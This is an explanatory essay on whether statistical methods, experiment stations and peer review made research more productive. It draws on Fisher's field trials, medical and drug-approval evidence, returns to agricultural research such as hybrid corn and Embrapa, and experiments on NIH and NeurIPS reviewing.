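An experimenter who varies one fertiliser at a time compares untreated plots with plots that get only nitrogen, only phosphate or only potash. With four plots in each group, she needs 16. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, also counts 16. Six untreated plots and three for each fertiliser, 15 in all, would give equally precise comparisons, because 1/6 + 1/3 equals 1/4 + 1/4. The factorial design still needs only about half as many plots, and its advantage grows with the number of factors.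 With five factors, it takes 32 plots, while one-at-a-time testing with equal groups takes 96.

Factorial designs also reveal whether one factor changes the effect of another. Yates reports an experiment on peas at Biggleswade in Bedfordshire, with three plots for each combination. The yields below are in pounds per plot.

| Other fertilisers | Without nitrogen | With nitrogen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
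| None | 51.4 | 63.8 | 12.3 |
| Phosphate | 54.3 | 57.9 | 3.6 |
| Potash | 52.0 | 54.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | 50.5 | 54.4 | 3.9 |

Nitrogen raised the yield by 5.6 pounds on average, while potash lowered it by 4.0. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have concluded that nitrogen had little effect.

To judge whether such differences could be due to luck, Fisher used the analysis of variance, which he first published in 1923. It splits the total variation in yield into a part due to blocks, a part due to each treatment and a remainder that measures error. In the pea experiment, 39 percent of the variation came from differences between blocks, which would otherwise have counted as error. The variation due to nitrogen was 12 times the amount expected from error alone, and luck would produce a ratio that large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The apparent clash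 between nitrogen and potash was small enough to be luck.

### How much the designs gained

Fisher's ideas spread before anyone had much evidence of how well they worked. Speed (1990) writes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher could not point to a single successful experiment designed and analysed on his principles when he published them in 1926. The first experiment with three fertilisers at two levels was in 1928, according to *Field experiments of factorial design* (Wishart, 1938). By 1935 researchers had used the designs for sugar in Australia, rubber in Malaya, potatoes in Canada, cotton in Sudan and textiles in Britain.

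Yates measured the gains from blocks and Latin squares by reanalyzing Rothamsted's experiments from 1932 and 1933. He calculated how large the errors would have been if the experimenters had scattered the treatments at random over the whole site. Blocks had removed 26 percent of the variation on average, and Latin squares 44 percent. A Latin square with 56 plots was therefore about as informative as a fully random layout with 100.

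Factorial designs improved efficiency less in practice than in theory. Testing more combinations requires larger blocks, which contain more varied soil, and Wishart had warned in 1934 that this could make the designs inefficient. Yates compared ways of testing three fertilisers at three levels each on 54 plots. Separate experiments could use small Latin squares, which had about half the error per plot. But every plot of the factorial design provided information on all three fertilisers, which tripled the number of plots behind each comparison, so the factorial design was still 50 percent more efficient.

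Another technique, confounding, keeps blocks small by giving up information on combined effects that are probably negligible. Among 66 Rothamsted experiments that used it, efficiency rose by more than 25 percent in over half and by little or nothing in about a third.

These percentages measure the information from an experiment, not the discoveries that follow from it. Suppose a breeder tests eight varieties and keeps the one with the highest measured yield. The varieties' true yields have a standard deviation of 5 percent, and so do the measurement errors. If both are normally distributed, the chosen variety will on average be 5.0 percent better than the average of the eight. Cutting the error variance by 44 percent raises this to 5.7 percent, so each round of selection becomes 13 percent more productive. With perfect measurement, the chosen variety would be 7.1 percent better. Better measurement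 can therefore give this breeder only a one-off gain of at most 41 percent, unless it also lets her test more varieties.

The comparison with fully random layouts also overstates Fisher's improvement, because experimenters before him did not assign treatments at random. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", favoured balanced, systematic layouts. He argued that they were more precise and that Fisher's worry about the estimate of error was mostly theoretical. Speed thinks Gosset was right about this. But Yates rejected Gosset's preferred layout, in which strips of each new variety grow beside strips of a standard one, because it uses so much land for the standard variety. On two fields of known yields, Latin squares had about the same error per plot without that waste.

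In a later note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher wrote that experimenters had somewhat confused his two aims, more precision and a valid estimate of error. Randomisation serves only the second aim. It makes a researcher less likely to believe in a fertiliser that does nothing, but it does not make a good fertiliser easier to find. The estimate of error also applies only to one field in one year, and Speed points out that yields often vary far more from year to year and place to place than between plots in the same trial.

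### Trials on patients

The best-known early randomised trial in medicine tested streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed it, and Britain's Medical Research Council published the results in 1948. Britain had too little of the drug for everyone, so the researchers could justify a comparison group. They used random numbers to assign 55 patients to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone, and specialists read the X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. After six months, 4 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 in the other group.

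The trial also showed that many patients improved and then relapsed because the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. After five years, the death rates in the two groups were much closer. A later trial by the Council found that adding a second drug greatly reduced resistance. In this case, careful testing helped researchers find a better treatment as well as check an existing one.

More often, trials lead doctors to stop using a treatment. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible treatments work and that a test detects 8 of those 10. If the test also passes 30 percent of the useless ones, doctors end up with 8 good treatments and 27 bad ones. A stricter test that passes only 5 percent of the useless ones leaves them with the same 8 good treatments and 4 or 5 bad ones. The share of accepted treatments that work rises from 23 to 64 percent, so researchers who build on accepted treatments waste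 much less effort.

A federal review of American drugs provides a measure of how many treatments were ineffective. Until 1962 a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress also required evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had settled the status of about 3,300 products and judged 1,051 of them, about a third, ineffective.

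Sometimes the rejected treatment was dangerous. In the 1980s American doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1,498 patients received either one of two such drugs or a placebo. The researchers reported in 1991 that 63 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 on the placebo.

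Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer choose whichever result looked best. Ordinary care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

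### New drugs per research dollar

Stricter testing is more likely to have reduced measured research productivity in pharmaceuticals than in any other field. Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. Drugs became more expensive to develop even though chemists learned to make and screen far more compounds over the same period.

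Economists have tried to measure how much of this was due to the 1962 law. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, and blamed the law for most of the drop. But other countries' drug companies were also finding fewer drugs. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If nothing else explains the difference, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

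An 80-fold fall is a little more than six halvings, and the law accounts for one of them on this estimate. The law also can't explain why productivity kept falling for decades after companies had adjusted to it. Scannell and his co-authors list four main causes, which are increasingly cautious regulators, competition from good older drugs, overspending, and too much faith in mass screening, but they did not estimate how much each contributed.

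Testing and competition from older drugs are hard to separate, because the size of a trial depends on the size of the improvement it must detect. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is

16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average death rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. For streptomycin, which cut deaths from 27 to 7 percent, the rule gives about 56 patients per group, almost exactly what the researchers had. A drug that cuts deaths from 8 to 7 percent needs about 11,000. The same standard of proof costs about 200 times as many patients once good treatments exist. So part of the fall came from testing, but only because the remaining improvements were smaller.

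Counting approvals also exaggerates the fall, because some of the early drugs did not work. If a third of them were useless, the number of effective drugs per dollar fell about 50-fold instead of 80-fold. A 2020 follow-up that Scannell co-wrote reported that the decline had stopped around 2010.

Better statistics may even be part of the remedy. In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the search for rare successes among many candidate drugs. They found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the drug's effect in patients by 0.1 could help more than screening ten times as many candidates. Large clinical trials provide the evidence needed to judge which laboratory tests to trust, but that evidence comes late and is very expensive.

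### Experiments in business

Companies with websites can run randomised experiments cheaply. In an A/B test, software randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares how the two groups behave. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed about 35,000 technology start-ups week by week from 2015 to 2018. Only 7.6 percent used A/B testing software at the start, and fewer than 17 percent used it at any point in the study. Adopting it was associated with 11 percent more page views and a 9 to 18 percent higher rate of new products.

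Adopters were also more likely to have weeks with more than 100,000 page views and weeks with none. The higher chance of a week with no views was concentrated among younger firms, which Koning and colleagues interpret as failing faster. An entrepreneur who learns early that an idea is bad can move on to another one. Firms with experienced managers gained most, probably because they had better ideas to test.

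The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, puts the improvement at 30 to 100 percent after a year of use, several times the earlier estimate. Such a large gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the economists compare adopters with other firms. The software was not assigned at random, and a start-up may buy it just when it has raised money or hired a good manager. Page views are also a poor measure of social benefit, since one site may draw its new visitors from another.

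Arnaldo Camuffo, Alessandro Cordova, Alfonso Gambardella and Chiara Spina avoided the problem of self-selection by running a randomised trial of the scientific method, published in 2020. They gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. Half of the founders also learned to state a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. Over about a year, these founders earned more than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up.

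A larger study by Camuffo and others (2024) combined four such trials, covering 759 firms. This time the trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to change direction a few times, while other founders more often never changed or changed many times. Training thus improved decisions about which ideas to drop, but a year or so is too short to tell whether it produced more successful companies. Start-ups that young usually earn little, so a few firms can determine the average difference in revenue.

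### Effects on national growth

We found no study that isolates the effect of statistics on national growth, partly because no comparable country went without statistical methods. Estimates of the returns to farm research cover programmes that used Fisher's experimental designs, but they do not separate the effect of the designs from that of the breeding.

Much of the benefit would also be missing from growth figures. When the FDA took an ineffective medicine off the market, patients were better off, but measured output could fall, because sales of useless drugs count towards national income as much as sales of effective ones. The lives saved when doctors stopped prescribing a harmful drug to heart patients also hardly show up in productivity statistics.

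Even a large effect on discovery would be hard to see in growth figures. If statistics had made all research 50 percent more productive overnight in 1935, the gain Yates estimated for his three-fertiliser experiment, technology in 1985 would have been about 13 percent higher than otherwise. This uses the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with research effort growing 4.3 percent a year and φ at −2.1. The gain would have added an average of 0.24 percentage points a year to growth, over a half-century in which American productivity growth rose and fell by a percentage point or more for other reasons.

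## What were the returns to agricultural research?

Economists have estimated the returns to farm research more often than to any other kind of research. *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2017) draws on a database of 2,829 estimates from 492 studies. Three quarters of the internal rates of return analysed in the paper are above 23 percent a year, and the average is 63 percent. Much of the farm research took place at experiment stations, which run trials on crops, soils and livestock to benefit farmers in general.

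### The experiment station

In 1843 John Lawes, an English landowner with a fertiliser business, began trials on his estate at Rothamsted with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert. They grew wheat on the same field every year and gave each strip a different treatment. Justus von Liebig, the founder of the Giessen laboratory, had argued that crops took enough nitrogen from the air and needed only minerals from the soil. On Lawes's field, wheat that got only minerals did little better than wheat that got nothing, and adding nitrogen raised the harvest sharply. An ordinary farmer could hardly have settled this question, because the trials took many seasons and meant deliberately growing poor crops on some of the land.

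Connecticut opened the first American state station in 1875. The Hatch Act of 1887 then gave every state $15,000 a year for a station of its own. As Huffman and Evenson (2006) explain in *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts on State Agricultural Productivity?*, the states or their stations chose research that suited local needs. Most stations belonged to land-grant colleges, which states had founded with the proceeds of federal land under an 1862 law. From 1914 the federal government also helped pay for extension agents, who demonstrated the stations' results to farmers.

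Public funding for agricultural research made sense because a farmer who finds a better crop rotation can't stop the neighbours from copying it, and so has little reason to pay for trials.

### Breeding hybrid corn

The most famous product of the American stations was hybrid corn. Breeding a double cross took five steps.

1. The breeder ties paper bags over a plant's tassel, which makes the pollen, and over its ear, which bears the seed. She then dusts the ear with pollen from the same plant.
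2. She repeats this for several generations. Each one halves the share of genes for which the plant carries two different versions, so a sixteenth of the original share remains after four generations and a sixty-fourth after six. The line now breeds true. It is also weak, because harmful versions of genes no longer have a healthy partner to mask them.
3. She plants rows of two such lines, A and B, in an isolated field and pulls the tassels off the A plants. All the seed on the A plants must then come from B's pollen.
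4. She does the same with two other lines, C and D. The next year she crosses the A–B plants with the C–D plants, which gives the double-cross seed that farmers plant.
5. She tests the crosses in field trials and keeps the best.

The last step is the hardest, because 100 inbred lines make 4,950 possible single crosses and nearly 12 million double crosses. In 1934 the breeder Merle Jenkins showed that the double cross (A×B)×(C×D) yields roughly the average of the four single crosses A×C, A×D, B×C and B×D. Breeders could therefore test a few thousand single crosses and predict the yields of the double crosses. By the 1960s they had inbred lines vigorous enough to produce seed cheaply, and seed companies began to sell single crosses instead of double crosses.

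Farmers have to buy hybrid seed every year because seed saved from the harvest loses some of its vigour. This gave seed companies a dependable income and a reason to fund their own research.

### Corn yields

The US Department of Agriculture's yield records begin in 1866. From then until the mid-1930s, American farmers harvested about 26 bushels of corn an acre, with good and bad years but no upward trend. The first fifty years of the Hatch Act therefore had no visible effect on the national corn yield. There may still have been some progress. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode argue that a good deal of wheat breeding succeeded in this period, but that yields stayed flat because pests were spreading and farmers were moving onto colder and drier land.

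Yields began to rise in the late 1930s, and since the mid-1950s they have risen by about 2 bushels a year.

| Year | Corn yield, bushels per acre | Two extra bushels as a share of that yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 55 | 3.7% |
| 1980 | 91 | 2.2% |
| 2000 | 137 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 179 | 1.1% |

Corn yields have risen by a steady number of bushels each year, so their percentage growth has slowed. Yields doubled in the twenty years after 1955. At 2 bushels a year, the next doubling would take about ninety years. In the idea production function, a constant yearly gain from constant research effort would mean that φ is zero. Seed companies and experiment stations spent more and more on corn research, so φ for corn must be below zero.

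Hybrids explain only part of the sevenfold rise. Their early advantage was only 15 to 20 percent, and farmers later added nitrogen fertiliser, weedkillers and better machinery. The breeder Donald Duvick grew hybrids from different decades side by side and attributed about half of the long-run gain to breeding. The newer hybrids did better mainly because they tolerated crowding, so farmers could plant more of them per acre. With plenty of room, they yielded little more per plant than the older ones.

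Wheat is a useful comparison, since American farmers grew almost no hybrid wheat. Wheat yields still rose about fourfold over the same period, from about 13 bushels an acre to about 50. Berlan and Lewontin (1986), in *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, note that from 1937 to 1945, when hybrids were spreading fastest, wheat yields grew 4.4 percent a year and corn yields 2.8 percent. They accuse agricultural scientists of crediting hybrids with gains that came from several sources. Eight years is a short period for such a comparison, though, and weather affects the two crops differently. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, doubts that hybrids had a clear economic advantage even in 1936. He argues that the droughts of 1934 and 1936 persuaded many farmers to switch, and that later hybrids improved enough that they didn't switch back.

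### Griliches's two figures

In 1958, Griliches made the first formal estimate of the return to farm research. He counted public and private spending on hybrid corn research from 1910 to 1955. He calculated the benefits as the value of the extra corn, assuming that hybrids yielded 15 percent more, minus the extra cost of the seed.

He then converted these sums to 1955 values at 10 percent interest. The research had cost $131 million. The benefits up to 1955 came to about $6.5 billion, which would yield $654 million a year forever at 10 percent, and he expected new benefits of $248 million a year after 1955. The total of $902 million a year is 689 percent of the cost, which he rounded to 700 percent. He also reported an internal rate of return of between 35 and 40 percent.

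Both figures can describe the same project, depending on the interest rate applied to the years before it earns anything. Suppose a programme spends $1 now, earns nothing for twelve years, and then earns $22.70 a year for ever. At 10 percent interest, the dollar grows to $3.14 by the end of the wait, and $22.70 is about 720 percent of that. At 40 percent interest, the dollar grows to $56.70, and $22.70 is 40 percent of that.

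The 700 percent figure is therefore a benefit–cost ratio of about 70 multiplied by the interest rate of 10 percent. Griliches preferred this measure to the internal rate of return, which he disliked because it "values a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933". A dollar grows to that amount in 23 years at 40 percent, compared with $9 at 10 percent. Later economists mostly ignored his advice, and 93 percent of the estimates in the database are internal rates of return.

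Griliches also warned that he had chosen a successful case. He compared his estimate to the return on an oil well that struck oil, with the cost of the dry holes left out.

### Farms near the stations

Researchers can avoid selecting only successful inventions by studying the places where research happened. Most Hatch Act stations opened at existing colleges, so the states had not chosen the sites with the new research money in mind. *Research Proximity and Productivity* (Kantor and Whalley, 2019) found that farmland near a new station became more productive than land farther away for about 20 years. The advantage then shrank and has now largely disappeared.

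Kantor and Whalley conclude that distance from the stations mattered less once extension agents, cars and telephones carried discoveries to remote farms. If they are right, the measured effect was disappearing because the benefits of research were spreading. But nearby farms would also lose their advantage if the stations' early work went out of date, and comparing near and far farms can't easily rule this out.

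Andrews (2021), in *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output*, compared the counties that won a land-grant college with the runners-up. The choice between finalists was sometimes close to random. In 1883, representatives of four towns in the Dakota Territory could not agree on which town should get the agricultural college, so they drew lots and Fargo won.

After a college opened, its county had about 70 percent more patents a year than the runner-up counties. It was also about five times as likely to introduce a new wheat variety, although the data cover only 227 varieties in a century. The effects on crop yields and farm output were small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The college counties' lead in innovation grew after the Hatch Act, which suggests that research money produced inventions.

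It is less clear whether farmers wanted the inventions. The most widely grown American wheat in 1919 was Turkey, with almost 30 percent of the acreage. Immigrants had probably brought it from Russia in the 1870s. The most popular variety from a land-grant college had about 3.5 percent. This evidence stops in 1922, before hybrid corn.

### Whole research systems

Huffman and Evenson studied the return to American public farm research as a whole. They related the total factor productivity of farming in 48 states from 1970 to 1999 to each state's accumulated research spending. They also counted research in nearby states with similar climates and soils, because a variety bred in Iowa may help farmers in Illinois. They estimated that an extra dollar of public research earned a real return of 49 to 62 percent a year.

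Brazil provides the best evidence from a poorer country. Its yields of maize, wheat and rice were almost flat between 1950 and 1970, and foreign varieties did badly on its acidic soils. In 1973 the government founded Embrapa, a public research corporation that later opened laboratories in every major region. Its scientists helped farmers treat the soils of the Cerrado, a huge savanna, and in 1980 they released a soybean for tropical latitudes. The Cerrado's share of Brazil's soybean crop rose from no more than 5 percent in the 1970s to 42 percent by 2006.

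Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2026), in *Public R&D Meets Economic Development*, measured how closely each municipality's climate, terrain and soil resembled those around each Embrapa laboratory. A municipality became more exposed to Embrapa whenever a laboratory opened in a more similar place than any before it, even if that place was far away. Productivity rose with exposure, and it had not been rising faster in the more exposed municipalities beforehand. Only the crops that Embrapa worked on improved. When the economists replaced the real laboratory sites with other plausible ones, they almost never found as large an effect.

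Embrapa is estimated to have raised Brazil's farm productivity by 110 percent, which is 39 percent of the total growth in productivity since 1970, with a benefit–cost ratio of 17. The costs include failures, such as a long cassava programme that has not produced a commercial variety. The national estimate relies on a model to extrapolate from differences between municipalities, and it assumes that public research would otherwise have stayed at its initial level. Without Embrapa, universities or companies might have done some of the work, although opening a centre seems to have encouraged other scientists to study its crops.

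### Recalculating the published returns

An internal rate of return of 60 percent does not mean that a country could put money into research and watch it compound at 60 percent a year. The calculation implicitly assumes that farmers and consumers can reinvest every benefit at the same rate. The modified internal rate of return assumes that they reinvest at an ordinary rate of interest. If δ is that rate and *T* is the number of years, then

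modified rate = (1 + δ) × (benefit–cost ratio)^(1/*T*) − 1

*Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* (2020), the published version of the recalculation, gives a median of 37.5 percent a year for 2,627 reported internal rates of return. For the 2,126 estimates that Rao and colleagues could convert, the median modified rate is 16.4 percent and the median benefit–cost ratio is 5.4, with δ at 10 percent and *T* at 30 years. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to about $14,000 at 37.5 percent and about $95 at 16.4 percent. At 10 percent it grows to $17.45, and dividing $95 by $17.45 gives the ratio of 5.4.

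The 2017 version gives almost the same median modified rate, 16.9 percent, but a median benefit–cost ratio of 24.8. Under the formula above, that rate corresponds to a ratio of about 6.1 if δ is 10 percent, as stated, and 24.8 if δ is 5 percent. The lowest estimate in the 2017 paper is also inconsistent. It pairs a modified rate of 5.3 percent with a ratio of 1.1, but a project that earns less than the 10 percent discount rate must have a ratio below 1. The median ratio of 24.8 is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and 5.4 is the figure to use.

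The conversion is approximate even in the published version. Few studies report enough detail to calculate a modified rate of return directly, so Rao and colleagues used 412 estimates that had both a rate of return and a benefit-cost ratio to predict the rest from the relationship between the two. The choice of measure also changes how projects rank. In the 2017 version, with a discount rate of 5 percent, many of the 412 estimates moved more than 100 places.

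### Successes and assumed delays

Evaluating mostly successful research can inflate the estimated return many times over. If one project in ten succeeds with a benefit–cost ratio of 50 and the rest produce nothing, the ratio for the whole programme, assuming equal costs, is 5. The database shows signs of this bias. The median internal rate of return is 42 percent for studies of crops and 56 percent for livestock, but 28 percent for studies of agriculture as a whole, which are more likely to include the failures. Many evaluations also leave out damage such as the nitrogen that washes from cornfields into rivers.

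The assumed delay between research and benefits matters even more. Huffman and Evenson assumed that a year's research has no effect for two years, a growing effect for seven, a constant one for six and a declining one for twenty. They chose this pattern in advance because research spending changes so little from year to year that the data can't separate the effects of each year's spending. Under this pattern, a return of 55 percent means that a dollar brings in about $67 over 35 years. If the same $67 arrived ten years later, the return would be about 21 percent.

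Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and two co-authors (2011) studied the same 48 states, allowing up to fifty years for research to take effect. They reported a benefit–cost ratio of 21 for a state's own research, or 32 including benefits to other states, but a return of only 9 to 10 percent a year. Part of the gap with Huffman and Evenson's 49 to 62 percent comes from calculating the rate differently. Public farm research is a good investment by either estimate, but the higher one depends heavily on the assumptions.

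### Faster research or a good investment?

A high rate of return doesn't show that researchers were discovering things faster, because the return also depends on the value of the harvest they improve. Suppose a million-dollar programme raises a crop's yield by 1 percent. If the crop is worth $4 billion a year, roughly the value of American corn in the 1950s, the gain is $40 million a year. If the crop is worth $40 million a year, the gain is $400,000. The researchers were equally productive in both cases, but the return is a hundred times higher in the first.

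High returns can also mean that governments spent too little, because a government that funded every worthwhile project would earn only an ordinary return on the last one. Alston, Pardey and Rao (2021) interpret the evidence this way in *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D*. Across 722 estimates for poorer countries, they found a median benefit–cost ratio of about 10 and no sign that recent research has lower returns than older research. Returns can hold up even as percentage growth in yields falls, because each percentage point is now worth more on a larger harvest.

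There is some evidence that improvement in farming became faster. Corn yields were flat for seventy years and have been rising for almost ninety, far longer than a single switch to better seed could explain. The economist Bruce Gardner estimated that American farm productivity grew about 0.2 percent a year from 1910 to 1938 and about 1.6 percent a year after that. Farming was then about 7 percent of the economy, so the acceleration added roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to national growth, and less as farming's share shrank. But tractors and cheap fertiliser arrived in the same decades, and seed companies greatly increased their research. Berlan and Lewontin argue that breeders might have improved ordinary corn just as well, but that companies had no reason to pay to develop seed that farmers could save.

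The Embrapa study comes closest to separating research effort from the way a country organises it. If Embrapa had spent its entire budget at one centre in Rio de Janeiro, the benefits would have been more than two thirds smaller. Spreading the scientists across Brazil's climates and soils made the same money at least three times as productive. Under the broad definition, a network of local stations is a better method of invention, and the Hatch Act used much the same design in 1887. Most of the return to farm research still seems to come from spending money on valuable crops that earlier research had neglected. The gain from the network is one-off, because a country that already has a station in every region can't repeat it.

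## Does peer review improve science?

Under the Hatch Act, the experiment stations chose their own projects. Scientists now compete for most federal money for American university science. They write proposals, other scientists in the same field score them, and the agency funds those with the best scores. Journals also rely on scientists in the field. An editor sends a finished paper to two or three specialists, called referees, who advise on whether to publish it and what the author should fix.

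Journal review and grant review could improve research in different ways. Journal review may stop scientists from building on false results, while grant review may direct a budget towards projects that will yield more. Either effect would raise θ, the productivity of research effort. But both kinds of review also take up time that scientists could spend on research.

### A recent habit

The Royal Society began collecting written reports on submitted papers in 1832. However, Baldwin (2018), in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of “Peer Review”*, found that editors and funders treated outside reports as optional throughout the nineteenth century and for much of the twentieth. In 1936 the American journal *Physical Review* sent a referee a paper in which Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein withdrew it, complaining that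 he had not authorised the editor to show it to specialists before it was printed. The referee had correctly identified a mistake, and Einstein changed the conclusion before publishing the paper elsewhere.

*Nature* published James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA in 1953 without referees, and did not require refereeing until 1973. *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) dates the term "peer review" to the early 1970s.

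Grant review is younger than journal review but spread faster. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, has largely relied on outside scientists to judge applications since the end of the Second World War, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. In the 1970s, members of Congress accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, of running an "old boy" system. Baldwin describes the resulting dilemma for American scientists, who wanted to keep their influence over the money while the public demanded accountability. They defended refereeing as what made science trustworthy, and the belief that unrefereed work is not proper science seems to have started with that defense.

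The double cross, nylon, the transistor and the streptomycin trial all came before this dispute, so fast progress does not require peer review in its present form. American output per hour grew faster from 1920 to 1970 than it has since, but so much else changed around 1970 that the timing is very weak evidence against review. Science was also smaller then, so an editor in 1930 could know most of the people in his field and judge their papers himself. Few editors can do that now, so review may have become useful only as science grew.

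### What referees catch

Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues (2007), in *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*, searched the medical literature up to June 2004 and found 28 studies that compared different ways of running journal review. Nine tested hiding the names of authors or referees, which had no clear effect. Two suggested that review makes papers more readable and better reported. None showed convincingly whether journals publish sounder research with referees than without them. Jefferson and colleagues warned that this absence of evidence does not mean that review is useless. The question is hard to study partly because nearly every medical journal had adopted referees by then, leaving hardly any for comparison.

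Other researchers have tested reviewers directly. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) brings together 52 published studies that intervened in working review systems. In one, the editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent their reviewers a manuscript about an invented drug trial, containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, but only 15 recommended publication. In a similar test at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reviewers mentioned about two of the eight planted errors.

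Judging whether peer review is a reliable filter also requires evidence about what happens to good papers. Boudreau takes results like these as evidence that it is reliable, even when referees fail to list every fault. But most good journals reject most papers, so a referee who rejected everything would pass this test perfectly.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, referees papers much as journals do and has twice tested whether separate committees accept the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as chairs in 2014, in which two committees judged the same 166 papers. One accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, with 882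 papers and reviewers who did not know about the experiment.

| Outcome for a paper in 2021 | Actual number | Rough number if both committees had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted it | 99 | 46 |
| Only one accepted it | 203 | 310 |
| Neither accepted it | 580 | 527 |

The two committees agreed much more often than chance would predict, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They disagreed most about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with three in common. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because many papers are about equally good. The committees reached conflicting decisions on 23 percent of papers, or 16 percent if decisions that a committee had marked as borderline count as consistent.

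Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They split each reviewer's score into a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from the quality of the papers and half from reviewers' personal opinions.

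If three such reviewers each gave an independent opinion, the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other and settle on a view that another committee would not share.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no relationship to later citations. Among 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores were cited more. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Boudreau reaches the same view from experiments in many fields. But part of the pattern is a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range makes any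 relationship with citations harder to detect.

An older worry is that referees reward results they already expect. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent referees versions of one paper with the same methods but different results. They gave higher marks to the version that confirmed its hypothesis. About 31 percent noticed a planted contradiction in that version, compared with about 71 percent when the results went against the hypothesis. Only 67 referees replied, spread across five versions, so the size of the bias is very uncertain. If the bias is real, review could slow science most where a new result is surprising.

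Changing the rules of peer review seems to affect referees' speed more than their decisions. An economics journal cut its deadline from six weeks to four, and the typical report arrived 12 days sooner. Offering $100 for meeting the deadline saved another eight days, with no measurable change in the quality of reports. Programmes to train and mentor referees had little effect. Verdicts depended mainly on who the referee was. In a randomised trial at a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician as a reviewer improved how papers reported their results.

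Even a perfect filter at one journal has limited effect, because authors can submit rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least half of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other outlets. Rejection delayed those papers and perhaps moved them to less prominent outlets.

### One set of NIH grants, two conclusions

An NIH panel has about twenty members. Two to five of them read each application closely and write critiques. The panel then discusses and scores the applications, though in the years the main studies cover, panels dropped 40 to 50 percent without discussion. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

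Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, previous grants, career stage and university. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer related patents. Panels therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the applicant's record.

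Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, took the same data and kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. The NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 50 percent in a random draw. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

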